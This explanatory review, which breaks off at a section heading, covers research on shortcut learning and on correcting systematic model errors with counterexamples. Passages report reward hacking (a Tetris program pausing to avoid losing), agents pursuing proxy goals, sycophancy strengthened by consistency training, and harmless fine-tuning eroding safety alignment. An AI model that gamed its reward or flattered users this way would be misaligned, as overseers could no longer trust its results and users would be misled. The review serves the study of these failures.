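# Correcting systematic errors in trained models with counterexamples from outside their training data

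## What is a systematic error, and why can ordinary tests miss it?

A systematic error is a mistake that a model makes across a whole kind of input because of the rule it has learned, not by chance. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so a rule based on grass scored well on those photographs. Engineers can try to correct such a model by training it further on cases where the grass rule gives the wrong answer, such as beach cows and empty meadows. Researchers have studied whether this works, how many cases it takes and what else it disrupts, using toy experiments, theorems and current language models.

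### How training and testing work

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To train an image classifier, engineers collect examples, each one a picture with its correct label. The model computes an answer for a picture, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between that answer and the label into a single number: near zero if the model gave the right label a high probability, large if it confidently picked a wrong one. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the direction and steepness with which a slight change would raise the loss. The training program moves all the parameters a small step the other way,

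$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss on a batch of examples and $\eta$ for the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times. Only the model's outputs on the examples enter $L$. Two settings of the parameters that give the same outputs on every example have the same loss, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

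Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, with new and usually fewer examples. Agents, which act step by step in a game or on a computer, need a variation of this procedure because nobody has a correct label for each move. An agent has a policy, a function from its situation to its action. Its designers write a reward, a number that goes up when things turn out as they want, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

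To check a trained model, developers set aside a random part of their data before training and measure how often the model is right on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain what this test guarantees. The training distribution $P$ consists of the kinds of input in the training data, in the proportions in which they occur there. Training is meant to produce a predictor $f$ with a low expected loss on $P$. The set-aside data are fresh draws from $P$, so they give an unbiased estimate of that loss. This amounts to a guarantee about average performance on future data from $P$, but not on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from $P$ or very rare in it.

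### Shortcuts and counterexamples

The intended rule is the behaviour the designers wanted the model to learn. A shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the training distribution but not everywhere. A counterexample is a case on which the two rules disagree, together with its correct answer.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures generated the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between position and category. It had learned to judge by position, so a star at the top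 left is a counterexample to its rule. The researchers add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut. Which wrong rule a network learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data.

A systematic error differs from random error, in which a model gets scattered, unrelated cases wrong. It also differs from inability, which the ordinary test reveals: a model that cannot tell stars from moons anywhere scores badly. A network with a shortcut is competent and does generalise to new inputs. Geirhos and colleagues point to networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, and call this a failure "to generalise in the intended direction". More data of the same sort will usually reduce random error, and a bigger model may fix inability, but neither by itself supplies a case on which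 the two rules give different answers.

Agents also learn shortcuts, usually called proxy goals. One game-playing agent learned to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to fetch. Geirhos and colleagues also count flaws in the reward itself, and mention a Tetris program that paused the game so that it would never lose. That program earned the reward its designers had specified, but the reward didn't capture what they wanted.

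### Why a test from the same source cannot tell the rules apart

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the training distribution on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The two rules' accuracies on that distribution differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, as with the stars and moons, both rules get the same score on a test set of any size. If it is one in a thousand, a random test of 1,000 cases contains one counterexample on average, and about 37% of such tests contain none. A developer who sees only one failure in 1,000 cases will probably dismiss it.

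A model that relies on a shortcut may even score higher on an ordinary test than one that doesn't. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, so that each category tended to have a particular one of 22 JPEG settings, a cue that nobody looking at the pictures would think to use. They then trained networks on versions with a weaker or stronger link between setting and category. As the link grew strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs recompressed in the same way as the training set. Someone with only the second test would have reported steady progress. These links were artificial, but the team also measured a weak association between JPEG settings and categories in the original ImageNet. Networks trained on the larger edition of ImageNet, where the association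 is a little stronger, were also more sensitive to compression.

The same problem is easy to measure in text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a small classifier that reached 89.4% accuracy on a popular dataset for this task. The same architecture, trained on the second sentence alone, still reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This second model had no first sentence to compare, so its accuracy above chance came from wording that happens to go with particular answers.

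D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations, and the difference matters when planning a repair. In the first, which they call a structural failure, the misleading cue carries real information. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model must use the ink to get the best possible score on photographs from that source, and a corrected model will score worse on the ordinary test. In the second, which they call underspecification, many predictors reach practically the same score, some with the intended rule and some without, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

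An epidemic is a clear example. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, but also if $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so we cannot tell these two pairs of values apart from early case counts. Yet in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second.

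To test whether real networks behave like this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary choices in a training run. On the ordinary ImageNet test, all scored 75.9%, give or take a tenth of a point. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as wide. A network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures. The spread was only 0.3 points when brightness was altered, but where it was wide, the developer had unknowingly left the network's performance on altered pictures to chance.

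### The chest drain

The best-known medical case involves pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, in which air trapped inside the chest presses on the lung from outside. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested an existing network trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its overall result for pneumothorax matched the published one. A radiologist on the team then looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a drain, so he marked which pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed one.

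The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of the model's positive calls that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
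| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, because the films came from the same hospital records as the training data. The overall score of 0.87 therefore mostly measured how well the model did on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who can die from a collapsed lung.

The gap in performance between patients with and without drains does not quite prove that the network used the drain. Size could also contribute to the gap, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and a small one is harder for anyone to see. But the drain is conspicuous, it is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, and the errors are the ones we would expect if the network relied on it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues interpreted the gap as a sign that the network used the drain,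 and most later work has agreed.

How much of this persists in newer models is less clear. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models pretrained on X-rays together with text. Five did better on patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth was no better than chance at finding pneumothorax on a different set of films, so it had little performance to lose. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of the frozen image component of one of the same six models and found a gap of only 0.028 in AUC (0.840 against 0.812). They also inspected five unusual films by eye and found drains in three that the dataset listed as having none. Because of such label errors, none of these gaps is very reliable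 to the second decimal.

### Large language models

Larger models still have this problem. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models tie the grammatical form of a sentence to its topic. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia, always using the same sentence pattern for each type of fact. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 94% of questions correctly when they used the familiar pattern, but only 40% when questions about the same facts used a pattern from another topic. Replacing key words with their opposites should have spoiled the questions, but the model still scored 93%.

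One of their examples is a model that still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but nonsense of this kind drew the expected answer only 13% of the time in the fine-tuning experiment. The team also found signs of the same behavior in models they had not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, though on one of the two tasks Llama's score barely changed (0.84 to 0.81 with synonyms). Models that take both images and text make a similar error. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model of this type, named an object that was not there in 56 to 65% of test pictures made to show only the object's usual surroundings.

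### Validation data have the same blind spot

Suppose a team knows about the drain and wants to fix it. They will try several repairs, with various settings, and keep the best. To pick it they use validation data, a further portion set aside for choosing between versions of a model, and they normally cut this from the same pool as everything else. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out what follows: the validation data may contain the same misleading correlation, and then validation accuracy is a poor guide to whether the repair worked. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact picking up cues from the people around him.)

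In a hypothetical validation set of 1,000 films, the drain gives the right answer on 950. The unrepaired model relies only on the drain, so it scores 95%. The repaired model uses the lung itself and is right on 92% of films of every kind. If the team compares only the overall scores, it rejects the repaired model, even though that model gets 46 of the 50 counterexamples right and the unrepaired model gets none.

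Checking those 50 separately would have prevented the mistake, but only if someone had labelled them and there were that many. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, criticize papers that propose new repair methods because they have often tuned them on validation data with plenty of such counterexamples, which a hospital with a few hundred films will not have. When they compared repair methods with the bias left in the validation data, as it would be in practice, there were too few counterexamples to choose reliably between versions of a model. With only five counterexamples, one film changes the score on them by 20 points. The drain benchmark in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also leaves the bias in the validation data, where 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain, the same share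 as in the training data.

The team needs a stricter held-out test than usual, with cases of a kind that played no part in training or in choosing the method. If the cases are all counterexamples of one kind, the test is called a challenge set. Someone has to know or guess the shortcut before they can assemble one. Bender and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by having a generator produce altered images and asking a teacher, either a person or another model, whether the feature that changed is the one that matters.

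## Why does a model that fits its training data resist correction?

Training changes a model only through its errors on the training examples. A model that has learned a shortcut makes almost no errors on ordinary examples, so training on more of these examples will hardly change it. A counterexample produces a large error, but it may be too rare to change the model much, or the model may memorise it and keep the shortcut. A model with two features is small enough to show most of this by hand.

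Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is called the logit, $z$, and the model gives the positive label the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is above one half whenever $z$ is above zero. For a positive example with features $x$, a training step changes the weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,x.$$

The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is the error on that example, the probability the model assigned to the wrong label. Let the true feature be 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. The shortcut feature is 3 for ordinary positive examples and −3 for ordinary negative ones, and it has the wrong sign on counterexamples.

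### Ordinary examples do not count against the shortcut

Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and uses only ordinary examples. Each example raises the shortcut weight three times as much as the true one. (Negative examples have the same effect, because their features and the required change in the logit both have the opposite sign.) The true and shortcut weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3 and eventually reach 0.5 and 1.5. An ordinary positive example then has a logit of 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5 and an error of 0.0067, compared with 0.5 at the start. Another example now moves the weights only about one seventy-fifth as far as the first one did, and still in the same ratio.

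The shortcut in this example does no harm on ordinary data, but a shortcut can also help there, as the surgeons' ink marks do in the skin-cancer photographs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses regression on inputs that combine an object with a background correlated with the label. It measures reliance on the background by the covariance between the label and the model's output when the original background is kept but the object is replaced with an unrelated one. The paper proves a trade-off between this covariance and the test loss, which implies that relying on the background can improve performance on the training distribution. In such cases, more ordinary data would reinforce the shortcut.

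### Easy features come first

The shortcut got the larger weight in the example because its values were three times as large. How much a neural network relies on a feature also depends on how complex a function it needs to use that feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. A single cut separated the two classes along the simplest feature, but along the others the classes alternated in bands, so a network needed several cuts.

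In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and the network had 2,000 hidden units, enough to use them all. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the features among the test examples, which destroys the information in those features. Shuffling all 249 complex features left the AUC at 1.0, while shuffling only the simple one reduced it to 0.5, which is chance. So the network used only the simple feature, even though any of the complex ones could have predicted the label in its place.

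It is less clear how extreme this preference is on natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define one and prove the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than language models.

The preference also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares a network to someone who must write down a rule, and then the data given that rule, in as few bits as possible. A complex rule takes more bits to write down, but it saves bits on the data if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the true rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut and is never wrong, while the shortcut is wrong once in 1,000 examples.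 Recording the shortcut's exceptions takes about 0.0114 bits per example, so the true rule gives a shorter total only after about 88,000 examples. If the shortcut were wrong once in 20 examples, about 3,500 would be enough, and if it were never wrong, it would give the shorter total however much data there was.

On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that extra data can make a complex cue worth learning even if it is unreliable elsewhere.

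### Rare counterexamples are outweighed

Simplicity can't fully explain why models rely on shortcuts. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where the true feature is perfectly predictive and as simple as the shortcut, and the shortcut sometimes fails during training. Their classifiers still relied on the shortcut.

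If a positive counterexample with features (1, −3) is added to the training data, the two-feature model with weights 0.5 and 1.5 gives it a logit of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4. The model is confidently wrong, with an error of 0.982. The error on an ordinary example is 0.0067, so the counterexample's gradient is about 147 times as large.

If only 1 in 1,000 examples is a counterexample, the shortcut weight keeps rising. The 999 ordinary examples together raise it by 999 × 0.0067 × 3, or about 20, in units of the learning rate, while the counterexample lowers it by 0.982 × 3, or about 2.9. At these weights, the two effects would cancel if about one example in 148 were a counterexample.

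If we train on the counterexample alone, at a learning rate of 0.1, the result is completely different:

| Steps | True weight | Shortcut weight | Logit of counterexample | Logit of ordinary positive example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −4.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.65 |
| 15 | 1.13 | −0.39 | 2.30 | −0.04 |

The weights themselves were not hard to change. After five training steps, the model gets the counterexample right and still gives ordinary cases the right label with a probability of 0.84. After ten more, it has learned the opposite shortcut and gets ordinary cases wrong.

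Now suppose training continues on the mixture, with each step using the average gradient over all 1,000 examples. At first the counterexample's logit gets worse, falling to about −5 over roughly the first thousand steps. As the ordinary errors keep shrinking, the counterexample accounts for more of the gradient, and eventually its logit starts to rise. It passes zero after roughly 20,000 steps, compared with five steps when the model trained on the counterexample alone. The shortcut weight never disappears but settles near 1.15, where the two kinds of error balance, and the true weight slowly outgrows it.

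So a linear model trained for long enough on this mixture eventually classifies by the true feature. In general, when some set of weights can classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. For our four kinds of input (positive and negative, ordinary and counterexample), that classifier gives the shortcut zero weight, however rare the counterexamples are.

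Nagarajan and colleagues use almost the same four points to ask why real classifiers don't behave this way. Part of the reason is time, since few people would train for thousands of steps after the average loss had stopped improving noticeably. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance that causes this delay a statistical skew.

But limited training time isn't the only obstacle. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using so many derived features that it could fit every training picture. They added one number to each picture to represent background colour, correlated it with the label in training and reversed the correlation in the test. The stronger the correlation in training, the worse the test performance of the max-margin classifier, which is the one unlimited training would produce. Nagarajan and colleagues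 trace the remaining problem to a geometric skew in the data, and memorisation helps explain how such a skew can arise.

### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

A photograph contains details that appear in no other training picture, such as a speck of dust. We can imitate this in the two-feature model by giving each example a private feature, with the value 3 on that example and 0 on all the others. We then add a single counterexample to many ordinary examples and find the smallest weights that give every example a logit of at least 1 toward its correct label. These weights define the max-margin classifier.

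The solution's weights are about 0.357 for the true feature, 0.214 for the shortcut and 0.429 for the counterexample's private feature. The model gets all its training examples right, but it does so by memorising the counterexample and keeping the shortcut. A new counterexample lacks that private feature, so its logit is 0.357 − 0.643 = −0.286, and the model gets it wrong. If the training data contain three counterexamples, memorising each of them takes more weight in total, so the best solution relies more on the true feature. New counterexamples then have a logit of 0.591 − 0.409 = 0.182, and the model gets them right.

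Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in real networks. One task was to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or non-blond, and few of the blond celebrities were men. They tried to compensate by upweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that blond men counted as much in total as any other group. They then varied the size of the network and recorded the error on the worst-performing group.

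The smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% wrong in the test. The large networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of their worst group wrong in the test. Average test error still fell as the networks got larger.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how many examples a network must memorise under each rule. A network that uses the shortcut must memorise the exceptions to it, while one that uses a noisy true feature must memorise every example on which the noise is misleading, and these occur in all groups. They prove that the squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions for the shortcut and with the size of the whole training set for the true feature. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit, so the network learns the shortcut if exceptions are rare and the shortcut is less noisy than the true feature.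 In a linear version with at most one exception in 2,001 examples, they prove that a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. A small model with upweighting can get less than a quarter wrong.

The same analysis explains why upweighting failed. The max-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights. Upweighting changes the path of training, but a linear model that can fit all the data still converges to the same classifier. Removing ordinary examples does change the outcome, because a model that uses the true feature then has fewer noisy cases to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut the celebrity data to 3.4% of its original size to make all groups equally large. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small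 upweighted network trained on all the data. Average error was therefore no higher with the smaller dataset, although we shouldn't expect that to hold for every task.

These results apply to models trained until they make no errors on their training data. Sagawa and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced worst-group error in large models but raised average error somewhat. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) keep the basic explanation. They argue that a shortcut is especially harmful when combined with memorisation, because memorising the exceptions can bring the training loss to zero, which leaves no training signal for learning anything better. Their method uses the model's prediction for each example when that example is held out of training. If the model gets an exception right only after training on it, it has probably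 memorised that exception, and the method adjusts the logits to compensate.

### Do language models spring back?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as truthful answers or refusals of dangerous requests, a process often called alignment. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, claim that models are elastic, meaning that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour (resistance) and a fine-tuned one quickly returns to it under further fine-tuning (rebound). If they are right, a systematic error that comes from pretraining should be hard to remove with a small set of counterexamples and easy to bring back.

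Their argument goes through data compression. An encoder can use a model's predictions to compress text, spending $-\log_2 p$ bits on a word to which the model gave probability $p$, so a low prediction loss means a short code. Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as the best compressor of limited size for all its training data pooled together. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set added later. Their theorem says that, as $D_3$ grows, compression of $D_2$ deteriorates faster than compression of $D_1$, by a factor on the order of

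$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the aligned behaviour should deteriorate on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour. This is like two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches more.

The theorem assumes more than it may seem to. It describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. In actual fine-tuning the pretraining data are gone, and only the new examples contribute to the gradient. The pretraining data can still have an influence through the parameters they left behind, but the theorem doesn't show that this influence is proportional to their volume. It also relies on an assumption about how probability is distributed over possible texts, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. (There is also a slip in the presentation: the paper's measure of compression,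 as defined, goes up when compression improves, while the text beside it reads it the other way.)

To test for resistance, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model after one third, two thirds and all of the data. They collected the saved versions' answers to held-out prompts, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers ("forward") and later versions on earlier versions' answers ("inverse"). The loss was lower for inverse training in all 27 comparisons, so the direction of the difference is probably not due to chance. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the published table has no error bars.

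The lower loss is harder to interpret because the two directions use different target texts. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, any model would have a lower loss on them. All three saved versions had also been through some fine-tuning, so training the second on the answers of the first isn't a return to pretraining.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with better scores, fell faster and ended up lower than the others. Elasticity isn't needed to explain the fast initial fall, because a model that is confidently positive makes larger errors on negative examples, just as the counterexample in logistic regression pushed 147 times as hard as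 an ordinary case. But large errors alone would only close the gap between the models, not make the one that started higher finish lower, so this part of the result needs further explanation.

Still, the scores measured how positive or safe the answers were, not how close the model had come to its pretrained state. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. That fits the theory, but also the simpler idea that more capable models learn faster from any examples.

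Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, chosen in different ways, and measured how far each resulting model was from its pretrained and aligned versions, where 0 means identical predictions. Fine-tuning on examples with large gradients left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to its pretrained version than fine-tuning on examples with medium gradients did (0.14 against 0.18), and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). Attacks intended to elicit harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 18.4% after fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the medium-gradient examples. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

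This supports the claim that harmless fine-tuning can move a model back towards pretraining, but it explains little about why this happens. When Bach and colleagues checked whether large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained parameters, they found modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style, so the pull may have come from the format. There is good evidence that a little fine-tuning can undo earlier fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence for a restoring force that grows with the amount of pretraining data.

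### Training a model to agree with itself

The corrections described so far all depend on a teacher who supplies the right answer. Correct answers are expensive to collect, so developers also use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers across different samples or wordings of a question. The model itself usually generates the labels for this training.

The two-feature model's mistake gets worse if it is trained on the input (1, −3) with its own answer as the label. The model calls the input negative with a probability of 0.982, so the error measured against that label is only 0.018. The training step pushes the logit further below −4 and increases the shortcut weight. The input is unusual enough to expose the mistake, but it is a counterexample only when paired with the correct answer.

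Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to have one of four faults. The first was reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. The second was emergent misalignment, where training on risky financial advice leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. The third was sycophancy, which they produced with about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Always confirming the user's answer fits all of these examples, and in the test the models often confirmed wrong answers too. The fourth was using mentions of ambiance as a shortcut for telling positive restaurant reviews from negative ones. In the training set, every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review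 did, while the test used 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern.

| Fault | Average rate before consistency training | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 |
| Restaurant-review shortcut | 40.3% | 86 of 173 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 |

Consistency training thus made sycophancy worse in about three quarters of the runs. The restaurant-review shortcut shrank in almost exactly half of them, so consistency training did not entrench it. Two of the methods train a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it. On average, one increased the shortcut by 9.5 points and the other reduced it by 13.2, but neither showed a statistically reliable direction. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the shortcut shrank in nine runs out of ten, by 25.5 points on average. Reward hacking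 mostly improved in the smaller models but got worse in all ten runs at this size. Both results for the large models are tentative because they come from only one random seed.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that look the same from one answer to the next and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself explain why the restaurant shortcut didn't grow, even though it was a very simple rule.

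A control experiment separates the effect of fine-tuning models on their own answers from the effect of selecting or revising those answers first. When the researchers fine-tuned models on their single most likely answer, with no scoring, selection or revision, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average. It rose by 7.8 points when the models first revised their answers, and by 4.2 when the researchers kept the answer the model was most confident in. Selection and revision therefore probably caused some of the increase, though most of the differences were too small to establish with 20 runs.

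The model that training started from mattered even more. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. In the version that had already had instruction training with human feedback, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani also note that Irpan and colleagues had earlier reduced sycophancy with the same kind of training. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered correctly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so those answers were mostly correct when used as training labels.

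## How many counterexamples does a repair need, and of what kind?

Even with a teacher who supplies correct answers, a team has to decide how many counterexamples to use and which ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples in CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random reachable place. The trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

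The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. Larger percentages reduced this error further.

These agents encountered the random coins from the start of training, before they had learned any rule, so we can't tell from this experiment whether 2% would be enough to repair a finished agent. Even 2% can be a lot of counterexamples. In a run of 100,000 levels, it would be 2,000.

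A randomly placed coin is also an unusually informative counterexample, because it contradicts two different shortcuts that two parts of the system had learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its rule was to go right rather than to go to the wall. But the critic, which predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall.

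In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

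Counterexamples to "go to the corner square" were common here, since 24 out of 25 mazes contradict that rule if the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 25 squares. But they all fit a slightly looser shortcut, such as "go to the upper right and look for cheese there", which probably explains why so many of them had so little effect.

### When are counterexamples too rare?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain formally how a small share of counterexamples can fail to correct a model. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, which is the average total reward it collects under $R$, with later rewards counting for less. We scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

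A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, for example when the cheese is in the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the true goal. Distinguishing levels are counterexamples for agents, and the reward takes the place of the correct answer. They make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets in use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

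Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove (Theorem 1) that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in use but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return under the true goal.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on 99% of the training levels. On the other 1% it can lose at most the whole return of 1, so its average shortfall is at most

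$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01,$$

which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In use, every level is distinguishing. Among the policies that are optimal for the proxy, we can choose one that loses more than 0.5 on each of these levels, so its average shortfall there is more than $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. A policy can therefore look nearly perfect in training and lose more than half of the possible return afterwards.

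In this argument, only the share of counterexamples among the training levels matters. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a million training levels contain 10,000 counterexamples, and the proxy policy still passes. The logistic-regression example had a similar imbalance.

With the same $C$ and $\varepsilon$, this proxy policy stops passing when $\alpha$ reaches 0.04, because it then loses more than $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$ in training. A policy that pursued the proxy on only half of the distinguishing levels could still pass. The theorem describes only what training might return, because it makes no assumption about which rule is easier for a network to learn.

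To see what training does return, the researchers built three small grid-world games and varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Again, the agents trained on the mixture from the start. The standard method, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, needed very different shares:

| Game | Shortcut | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
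| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish, wherever the cheese is | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, even more than there are chests to open | About 10% |

So the 2% in CoinRun is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares above zero, so we don't know the minimum even for CoinRun. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish game.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

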